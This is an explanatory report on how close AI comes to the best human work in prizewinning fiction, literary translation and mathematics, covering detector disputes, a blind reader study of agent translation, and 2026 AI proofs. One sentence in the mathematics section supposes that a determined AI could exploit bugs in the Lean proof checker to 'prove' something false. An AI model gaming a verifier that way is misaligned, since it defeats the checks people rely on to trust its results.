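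The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished stories. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), its readers and judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five regional winners. One of the five was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. After the magazine Granta published it in May, readers alleged that AI had written it, and the AI detector Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated. Nazir denied this. He said that he dictates almost everything to his phone because a chronic health condition makes long periods at a desk difficult, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, talked to all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It concluded that none of them had used AI to write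 their stories, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026). Nazir then won the overall prize.

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October for his story "The Blue Fighter". *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza insisted that the story was entirely his own and reflected his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The organizers interviewed him, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent forensic investigator analysed his drafts. Kundizeza kept the award after the Caine Prize announced in November that the review had found four drafts, representing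 up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and no evidence that AI had produced the story.

The third dispute was over a full-length novel, Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*, and ended differently. The book was on the longlist for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, when the accusations began in September. Pangram gave the whole book a score of 95%, according to KultureGeek's *Goncourt 2026* (2026). Orélien said he had used AI only for historical research, according to Lautier's *IA dans un roman du Goncourt* (2026). The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list within days. It cited plagiarism in Orélien's earlier texts, as well as analyses suggesting that the novel was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI, according to Bouhadjera's *Plagiat, IA* (2026).

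In October Thélyson Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, said that an outside analysis had found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some working documents. *IA et Thélyson Orélien* (Bouhadjera, 2026) reports that Boréal concluded Orélien had used AI while preparing the novel, but didn't know how much of the text AI had produced or changed. Orélien admits the earlier plagiarism but still denies that AI wrote the book.

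Pangram's scores are hard to interpret. It made no errors on the 150 human-written passages in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 2%. The writers in that study all lived in the United States, and the detector may make more mistakes on Caribbean or Zimbabwean English, or on French. Even if the error rate were only 1%, checking 300 prizewinning works by human authors should produce about three false alarms, and only those would make the news.

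But rare, random errors can't easily explain the Commonwealth results. Pangram flagged three of the five regional winners as at least partly AI-generated. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human stories at random, the chance of three or more errors among five stories would be about 1 in 100,000. Either the detector is much less reliable on stories like these, or the Foundation's review missed AI use.

Vauhini Vara, who wrote the *Atlantic* article, said Pangram had rated every earlier Caine winner she tested as fully human. This makes it less likely that Pangram misreads the kind of story that wins the prize. But Fleming, in *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*, also reports complaints that such accusations fall mainly on non-white writers. Drafts and interviews are more direct evidence of how someone wrote a story than a detector's score, so the cleared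 stories should count as human work, and not as evidence of how well AI writes, unless better evidence appears. A low score wouldn't prove that a person wrote a story either, since Pangram missed 97% of the fine-tuned passages.

Even if AI had written one of the winning stories, the win wouldn't have shown that AI writes as well as the best humans, because the most celebrated living writers rarely enter competitions for unpublished stories. The Goncourt longlist is a harder test, because the jury chooses among the year's published novels in French. If AI wrote most of Orélien's novel, that would be strong evidence that AI can produce a book serious judges admire. But AI's share of the text is unknown, and Boréal's editors worked on the novel for about five months (Crouzet, 2026, *L’affaire Thélyson Orélien montre une chaîne du livre en crise*).

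### Prizes that allow AI

Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a short-story prize, accepts work written with AI. The organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 award (23%) as partly AI-created, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes for such work. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

AI seems to have given these entrants a large advantage, but they used it in very different ways. Of the three AI-assisted stories, the Grand Prix winner, "Genome Tower", apparently involved the least AI. Its author, Shamizui, seems to have used it only to name a fictional disease. En Shijima said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". Rino Takinouchi started with material from ChatGPT, then corrected confused pronouns and faulty logic, changed the ending and added new scientific material.

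Human selection and editing can make even a weak model's writing look good. In 2021 a collection of poems generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model far less capable than today's, won a Slovak prize for the year's best original poetry book. Two people had trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, selected from its poems and lightly edited them. The award shows that they could find good poems in its output, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could write as well as the best Slovak poets.

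Some prizes are also easy to win. Shen Yang generated all of "The Land of Machine Memories" with AI over 66 rounds of prompting, and it won second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest in 2023. The organizer knew how he had made it, but the judges did not. However, 18 stories shared the second prize, and about 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something.

A Japanese web novel is better evidence that AI can succeed at greater length. In 2025 it won the Grand Prix and the readers' prize in a fantasy competition run by the publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said AI had generated a large majority of it, and AlphaPolis later cancelled the printed edition. The result suggests that mostly AI-generated fiction can please the judges and readers of popular fantasy, though the best living novelists set a different standard.

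### When readers learn that AI was involved

Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the origin of each passage because earlier research had found bias in how people judge AI writing. The public disputes are only indirect evidence of how much an "AI" label changes a reader's opinion.

Before the accusations, a critic at the Montreal newspaper *Le Devoir* called Orélien's book an exceptional first novel and praised its precise language. The president of the Académie Goncourt said he had liked it very much and had never suspected AI. Two days later, the Académie removed it. As Crouzet points out, the text had not changed. The Académie said its role was to honour literature written by women and men, which is a reason to exclude an AI-generated novel however good it is. It didn't say that it now thought the novel badly written. The plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work came to light at about the same time,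 so we can't isolate the effect of the AI allegation.

The MFA writers commented on both value and quality. One said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". Another wondered whether she had preferred the AI passages because they were easier to read and less original. If so, she had misjudged their quality, and learning that AI had written them only prompted her to reconsider them.

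Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that AI books could sell even if labelling them as AI-written made readers like them less, because they would be much cheaper. A lower price gives prize organisers no reason to accept them. From 2027 the Caine Prize will require publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any use of AI. The Commonwealth Foundation has delayed its next competition until January while it reviews its entry rules, as The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports.

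## Literary translation

In the prose tests, the instructions said what happened in each passage, and the writers and models chose the words. Translators are given even more, because the original author has already settled the plot, the characters, the images and the order in which the reader learns things. If judges prefer one of two translations of the same page, the difference must lie in how the translators rendered it. This makes translation a precise but narrow test of prose, since a system could translate novels superbly without being able to invent one.

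Translations can differ in accuracy (whether they keep the meaning), fluency (whether they read naturally) and literary effect (whether they do to the reader what the original does). Take an invented French sentence, *Elle posa le couteau, et plus personne ne parla*, and two English versions:

- She put down the knife, and nobody said another word.
- Everyone stopped talking when she put down the knife.

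Both translations are accurate and fluent. "Picked up the knife" would have been inaccurate, and "no more person spoke" would not have been fluent. But in the French, the knife goes down and then the room falls silent. Only the version that starts with the knife keeps that order, and the other reveals the silence too early.

### A reader study of 15 novels

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with published translators on 15 recent, acclaimed novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. The English translations came out in 2025 or 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The comparison covered the opening of each book, about 8,000 words or 30 pages.

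The judges were 15 avid readers who read 12 to 120 books a year. Each read two of the openings in both the published translation and an AI version, without being told which was which. Every book had two readers, who read the versions in opposite orders. After at least a day's break, they reread the same openings in passages of about 300 words, with the two versions side by side. They highlighted good and poor phrases and chose the better version of each passage. They compared only the English texts, so they could miss a mistranslation that read smoothly.

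The AI version came from two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), which worked in a loop:

1. Claude Code studied the original and wrote a guide to its tone and terminology. The pipeline then split the text into chunks of about 1,000 tokens.
2. Codex translated each chunk.
3. Codex answered 25 questions about the quality of the chunk with yes, no or maybe, while Claude Code looked for faults in its accuracy, voice, dialogue and prose. A chunk passed if it got no "no", at most five "maybes" and no literary fault above the mildest grade.
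4. Chunks that failed went back for revision, in most runs for at most two cycles.
5. The pipeline joined the chunks, and Codex checked the whole draft for faults that show only over a distance, such as a term or a narrator's tone that changes halfway. Claude Code revised the chunks concerned, again for at most two cycles.

This is recursion within a single task, and the elaborate version added little. Ferstler and colleagues first tried it on 16 other books against four simpler set-ups, in which GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the text and then edited its own draft once. Six raters, five of whom co-wrote the study, ranked the agents' version first for five books and the best of the simpler set-ups first for four. More revision didn't help much either. Of the 130 chunks that still failed after two cycles, only 8 passed after a third. Of the 35 excerpts the agents translated for the whole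 project, 22 ended with faults that the agents had flagged but not fixed.

### What the readers preferred

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between whole excerpts (30) | 19 | 11 |
| Choices between passages (772) | 522 | 250 |
| Strong preferences between passages | 205 | 54 |
| Words marked good, per 1,000 | 108 | 69 |
| Words marked poor, per 1,000 | 43 | 101 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for wanting to read on | 66% | 54% |

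Twelve of the 15 readers said afterwards that they had expected AI translation to be worse or easier to spot. Still, the readers rated the human versions clearly higher for smoothness and for being acceptable as a published translation. They also rated the human versions higher for immersion and for wanting to read on, but those differences could be due to chance.

The AI's main weakness was uneven quality. In about 42% of its passages, readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor, compared with 12% of the human passages. In 13 of the 15 books, the amount of poor wording varied more from passage to passage in the AI version than in the human one. In Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, the AI wrote of a man that "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing", where the published translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to". The AI's phrase is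 intelligible and may be close to the Polish, but it makes an English reader stop. Elsewhere, readers sometimes preferred the AI's wording, such as "bento containers" where the human translator had "plastic containers".

The AI won between 31% and 34% of passages from each source language, but its share varied widely by book, from 4% for one novel to 88% for *Hooked*, translated from Japanese. Both readers of *Hooked* preferred the AI translation. So some readers can strongly prefer a machine translation to a good published one, though this result comes from only two readers.

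After reading both versions, the readers correctly identified the AI one in 17 of 30 cases, which is close to chance. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI writing, such as that it uses a lot of em-dashes, but these didn't help. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 times they preferred the AI version. They may have preferred a version because they thought a person had written it, or their preference may have shaped their guess. Either way, their guesses were so close to chance that a bias towards human authors can't have helped the real human versions much.

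### Why the passage result is stronger

The human versions won 19 of the 30 choices between whole excerpts (63%) and 68% of the 772 choices between passages. Only the passage result is statistically significant, mostly because it is based on many more choices. A fair coin gives 19 or more heads in 30 tosses about one time in ten, and even a 68% share of 30 choices, or about 20 wins, would not be significant by the usual standard.

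Those 772 choices come from only 15 people and 15 books, so they aren't independent. A reader who dislikes the AI's handling of one narrator will probably mark it down in passage after passage. Ferstler and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model. For a typical reader and book, they estimated odds of 3.28 to 1 in favor of the human passage. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.41 to 7.59, but lies entirely above 1. These are plain odds, so they don't need the square root that Chakrabarty and colleagues' figures did.

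Comparing passages is also a different task from comparing whole excerpts. When a reader sees two versions of a paragraph side by side, a clumsy phrase stands out against a better one. Over 30 pages, she has to weigh such phrases against everything else and compare the result with a text she finished earlier. The two readers of each book preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books, no better than chance. They agreed on 64% of passages, and on 80% of those where both thought one version was much better. The passage test is therefore a better measure of the quality of the writing, while the test of whole excerpts is closer to what a buyer of the book would notice.

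### Automatic judges and the limits of revision

Ferstler and colleagues also scored the passages with three automatic judges, and all three gave the AI higher marks on average. Their scores had a slight negative correlation with the readers' choices, between −0.08 and −0.32. One judge, LiTransProQA, gave the AI 0.996 and the human translators 0.920. The AI's high score is unsurprising because the agents had used a modified version of the same questionnaire to decide which chunks to revise. The other two judges, MetricX and COMET-Kiwi, also favored the AI, although they were not used in the pipeline.

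Revision may have achieved so little because the AI reviewers missed the faults that bothered readers.

For *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional translation companies assessed more than a million words of AI literary translation in seven language directions. The text consisted of first drafts by four models and AI revisions of those drafts. Revision reliably improved fluency and style, but accuracy improved less and less consistently. The professionals didn't compare any of the text with a published human translation, so their assessments can't show how close AI is to matching one. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) gives one reason such tests are rare. Bilingual literary experts are scarce and expensive, and that project used four AI models as judges instead.

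### Fluency against faithfulness

Translators have argued for two centuries about whether a translation that reads naturally must be less faithful to the original. If it must, no system could be the best at both fluency and faithfulness, and whether a system matched the best translators would depend on which quality the judge valued more. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for this trade-off in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations came from people, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open model.

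To measure fluency, they replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "Ivan asked Dmitry" became a name, a past-tense verb and a name. They then trained a simple program to tell translated paragraphs from paragraphs of novels written in English between 1800 and 1930. It was right 76% of the time. A paragraph's score is

fluency = 1 − P(translated),

so a translation counts as fluent if its grammar looks like that of an English novel. For faithfulness they used COMET-Kiwi, which compares a translation with its source and gives a score from 0 to 1.

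Across all the paragraphs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.04, which is almost nothing. But long paragraphs tend to score lower on both measures (−0.26 with faithfulness and −0.16 with fluency), and this hides part of the trade-off. The standard correction for length gives

(−0.037 − 0.264 × 0.157) / √[(1 − 0.264²)(1 − 0.157²)] ≈ −0.08.

Griebel and Underwood found a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness in both the human translations and Google's. In TranslateGemma's it was weaker and often not significant. Differences in one score account for less than 1% of the differences in the other, so on these measures a system that became more fluent would have to give up very little faithfulness.

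The human translations scored above 0.5 for fluency 28% of the time, compared with 21% for Google's and 15% for TranslateGemma's. Most of the paragraphs with high fluency and low faithfulness were also human. These may include real liberties with the text, but they may also include good solutions that COMET-Kiwi scores too low, since its scores went against readers' choices in the reader study more than any other judge's did. The fluency score also doesn't measure literary effect, so both versions of the sentence about the knife would probably score well.

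### General text

For ordinary text, the best-known test is the yearly evaluation by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Professional annotators mark the errors in each translation, and the organizers group together the entries whose scores they can't separate from the best. The entries include a human translation made for the test. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was there for only 6 of 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 pairs. The languages changed between the two years, so this isn't a clean trend, but AI was already ahead of the hired translators on many kinds of everyday text.

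Some of the advantage is in accuracy, which used to be the machines' weak point and which Hofstadter found lacking in Google Translate in 2018. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a sample from the 2024 test and found that AI systems were more accurate than the human translation. It also found that the systems' ranking changed with the evaluation method.

In the 2025 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues found fiction the easiest kind of text to translate. The choice of texts explains some of this, so the result is weaker evidence that AI can translate literature well. The English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from the website Archive of Our Own. The Japanese fiction was two stories from 1938 and 1942, chosen partly because the prose is accessible. The organizers deliberately picked difficult news, speech and social media texts, but they didn't have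 enough fiction to do the same with it.

WMT's latest evaluation, presented in Budapest in October 2026, is less useful for comparing AI with people because its published plans encouraged the human translators to edit machine output and left many language pairs without a human translation (WMT, 2026). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that still ranked the human entries. Machine translations that people had edited came first or second wherever they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge's developers warn that it may simply reward polish. If human judges agreed with its rankings, a person with AI would be better than either alone, but the question for 2060 is how AI compares with people who work without it.

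### Languages other than English

Most of WMT's language pairs go out of English, and AI often wins in those. For fiction, the little evidence available favours human translators. Ferstler and colleagues ran a small extra test on two novels, one translated from Japanese into Spanish, French and Polish, and the other from Polish into Japanese. Five native speakers preferred the published translation in 103 of 111 passages, or 93%. Four of the five also identified the AI version, and a Polish reader was completely sure after about a tenth of the text. Where the human translator used the ordinary Polish word for an obituary, *nekrolog*, the AI wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles".

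Five readers and two books are too few to settle anything, and some of the readers were researchers, not ordinary book buyers. But the result may simply reflect that models are trained on much more good English than good Polish. It also needn't conflict with WMT's results. WMT's annotators look for errors in news and social media posts, and its human translations come from translators hired for the test, whereas a published novel has usually had a literary translator and an editor. Many smaller languages lack even tests like these. *Building Large-Scale English—Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI-written fables, AI-made reference translations and mainly AI judges.

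### How far AI is from the best translators

AI translates fiction into English almost as well as the typical published translator. It wins about a third of the passages, while an equally good translator would win half. The gap may be slightly smaller than this suggests, because the study used acclaimed novels, and publishers probably give those to better translators than most books get. It may also be larger over a whole book, since nobody in the study read past the opening. A model is less likely to lose track of the plot when translating a novel than when writing one, because it can follow the original. But a joke on page 20 may depend on a word that returns on page 280, and a 30-page test can't show whether the AI would catch it.

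None of these studies directly tests the most admired translators. The reader study included some well-known ones, such as Bill Johnston, who translated *Needle's Eye*, and Antonia Lloyd-Jones. But each book had only two readers, too few to show whether these translators' lead over the AI is bigger than other translators'. The readers also couldn't judge what such translators are admired for, because that requires knowing the original's effects and how hard they are to reproduce in English.

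A proper test would give the same untranslated pages to several of these translators and to an AI system, and ask literary translators who know both languages to judge the results blind. It wouldn't need a large budget, as the reader study cost about $4,000, although leading translators would charge more than avid readers. Until somebody runs it, there is no direct evidence that AI translates as well as the best people, or that it never will. The faults that readers marked in the AI's English were mostly tangled sentences and unnatural phrases in some passages. Since the same system wrote good passages in the same books, these faults look more like lapses than a limit on its ability.

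## Mathematics and scientific research

Unlike translation, mathematics already allows a direct comparison between AI and the best people, because it has many problems that the best mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. AI systems solved several of these problems in the second half of 2026, and AI has come closer to top human level in mathematics than in any other field.

### FrontierMath

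The hardest test problems are in Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. University mathematicians wrote each one as a small research project. Solving one usually takes methods that only specialists know, combined in a way no textbook describes. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a very large whole number, that is hard to guess but that a program can check.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and has 43 problems in Tier 4. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish between the strongest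 models.

The two scores come from different versions, but the errors explain little of the rise. Even if the recorded answers to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, while the best model scored 5%.

A FrontierMath score does not show that AI can do a mathematician's job. The answer to each problem was already known, and a program checks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks with an argument that no journal would accept as a proof.

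### The first open problems

Open problems avoid both weaknesses if they really are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant that he personally didn't know of a solution.

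Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture of 1946. Erdős thought that among *n* points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than *n*, and the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and innovative in its use of ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so they must have understood it.

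In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who read the proofs told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had initially said that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, is to determine whether a fluid that obeys these equations and starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards, getting longer, thinner and faster while its energy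 stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as the official problem allows, so this proof left open whether a fluid can reach unlimited speed without one.

OpenAI describes how its staff and its agents found the proof:

1. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, asking some to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
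3. Staff used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
4. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into Lean and checking it.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The staff decided which problem looked promising and which ideas were worth sharing, but they didn't supply the proof.

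Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the general strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built solutions from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they produce infinite speed. In their version, adding the layers made the outside force too irregular for the prize problem. The agents appear to have completed the remaining step, which was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

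Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were working on closely related problems with AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about their work. The two men alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If unpublished ideas did reach the model, the proof would still be valid, but the agents had more help than OpenAI's account suggests.

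Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the paper don't contain the same proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore doesn't show whether the paper's proof has mistakes. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

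### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to TheZvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The average result took computing power equivalent to three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort. If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%, although OpenAI published only what it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

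One manuscript concerns the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians have tried to prove since 1859. The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that its nontrivial zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

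The position of the zeros determines how accurately a standard formula counts the primes. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in the count up to *x* is at most about *x* to the power θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. The new bound limits the error in that count to roughly 10³⁵, while the full hypothesis would limit it to 10²⁰. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had proved the new bound would have won a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40, "no questions asked".

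Other manuscripts are less secure. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum error rate because few experts had read the papers by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to have errors that may be serious. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release didn't endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

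Even specialists found some of the papers unreadable. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had sent them. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era and was more important than the Navier–Stokes proof. These judgements are compatible because a badly written paper can contain a great theorem.

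### The Riemann Hypothesis and after

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with only a four-page note to explain it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with the rapid progress near the end.

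The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, checked the code within a day. Several independent programs confirmed that each step follows from the ones before, and two of these programs come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The communities also certified that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computer scientist Scott Aaronson bets in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result will stand, although a determined AI could probably exploit bugs in Lean to "prove" something false. He also notes that when he was writing, no AI result with a Lean proof had needed retracting, while several without one had.

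Few people expected this so soon. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers had forecast such a result for 2050. Terence Tao, one of the leading living mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis, without AI. He had shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. If the proof holds up, AI will have equalled the best human work on this problem rather than surpassed it.

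Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about two formulas for a square grid of numbers. The determinant and the permanent add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no arithmetic procedure computes the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*, the size of the grid. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum that grows like

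exp((ln n)^(4/3)) = n^((ln n)^(1/3)).

The exponent on the right has no upper limit, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, and the conjecture follows. But the exponent grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, the proven minimum reaches *n*¹⁰ only when *n* has more than 400 digits, whereas the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The proof settles Valiant's question but leaves a huge gap between the proven minimum and the best known method.

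Experts usually need months or years to review a major theorem, so the results below are too recent for the usual refereeing.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth outside force | 8 September | Formal proof; experts think it correct, but the paper has a different argument |
| 372 groups of results | 6 October | Formal proofs of about 42% of main results; the rest only claimed |
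| Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a needle in as little space as possible, in every dimension | 26 October | Claimed; the model's output is public |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems | 26 October | Claimed; experts still examining it on 7 November |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem | 26 October | Only claimed; OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof |
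| Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Formal proof; outsiders have certified the statement and the steps |
| Valiant's conjecture | 23 November | Formal proofs; Anthropic's has passed outside machine checks, but no human review is on record |

*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also produced a disproof of the hypothesis. Agreement between two companies' models makes an error less likely, but both could have learned the same mistake from the literature.

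### Asking questions and building theories

Most of these successes began with a problem that someone else had stated and other mathematicians already cared about. A mathematician can tell when she has solved such a problem. Choosing a new question is harder to judge, because the question can be too easy, too hard or uninteresting, and its value may become clear only when an answer leads to something else. Erdős's lasting influence comes partly from the questions he left to others.

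A theory is a set of definitions and methods that makes many problems easier at once. Calculus is the best-known example. Before it, finding the area under each new curve took a new trick. Afterwards, a student could find most such areas by following rules. An AI system might prove a hundred theorems with unrelated arguments without producing a theory that makes the next theorem easier to prove.

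There is weak evidence that AI can choose research questions. Some of the questions in the October papers were very specialized or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anybody at OpenAI could have thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the system must also be able to tell which of its questions matter.

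A preprint that OpenAI published on 24 November suggests that recognizing an important result is difficult. Its main claim is that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* by *n* grids of numbers grows like *n* to the power of exactly 9/4. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step would also settle a question from the early 1970s about the smallest circuit that can detect duplicates in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't announced this as a discovery, and that Zamir isn't sure anyone there had noticed its importance. The step still needs checking, but if it is correct, a system produced a major theorem and outsiders had to point it out.

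The case that AI can build mathematical theories is stronger than it was in September. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results rest on a common framework from the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in any number of dimensions, and infers that AI is making general mathematical tools as well as solving separate problems. Reusing a method across several problems is part of building a theory. But people had studied the geometry of tensors for decades, and specialists will have to judge how much the models added.

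The Riemann proof might also contain a new theory. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. A proof now exists, but nobody can yet say whether it contains either, because it is too long and rough to read. Alpöge says he published it before mastering the mathematics around it.

### Research outside mathematics

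In most sciences, no program can confirm that a finding is right, let alone worth publishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI on this kind of research. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the human researchers' answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

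Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. The models were also weaker than the one that solved Navier–Stokes two months later. But the agents completed the engineering, so a lack of technical skill doesn't explain the rejections. They failed to produce research that experts would accept, even though people had chosen the questions for them.

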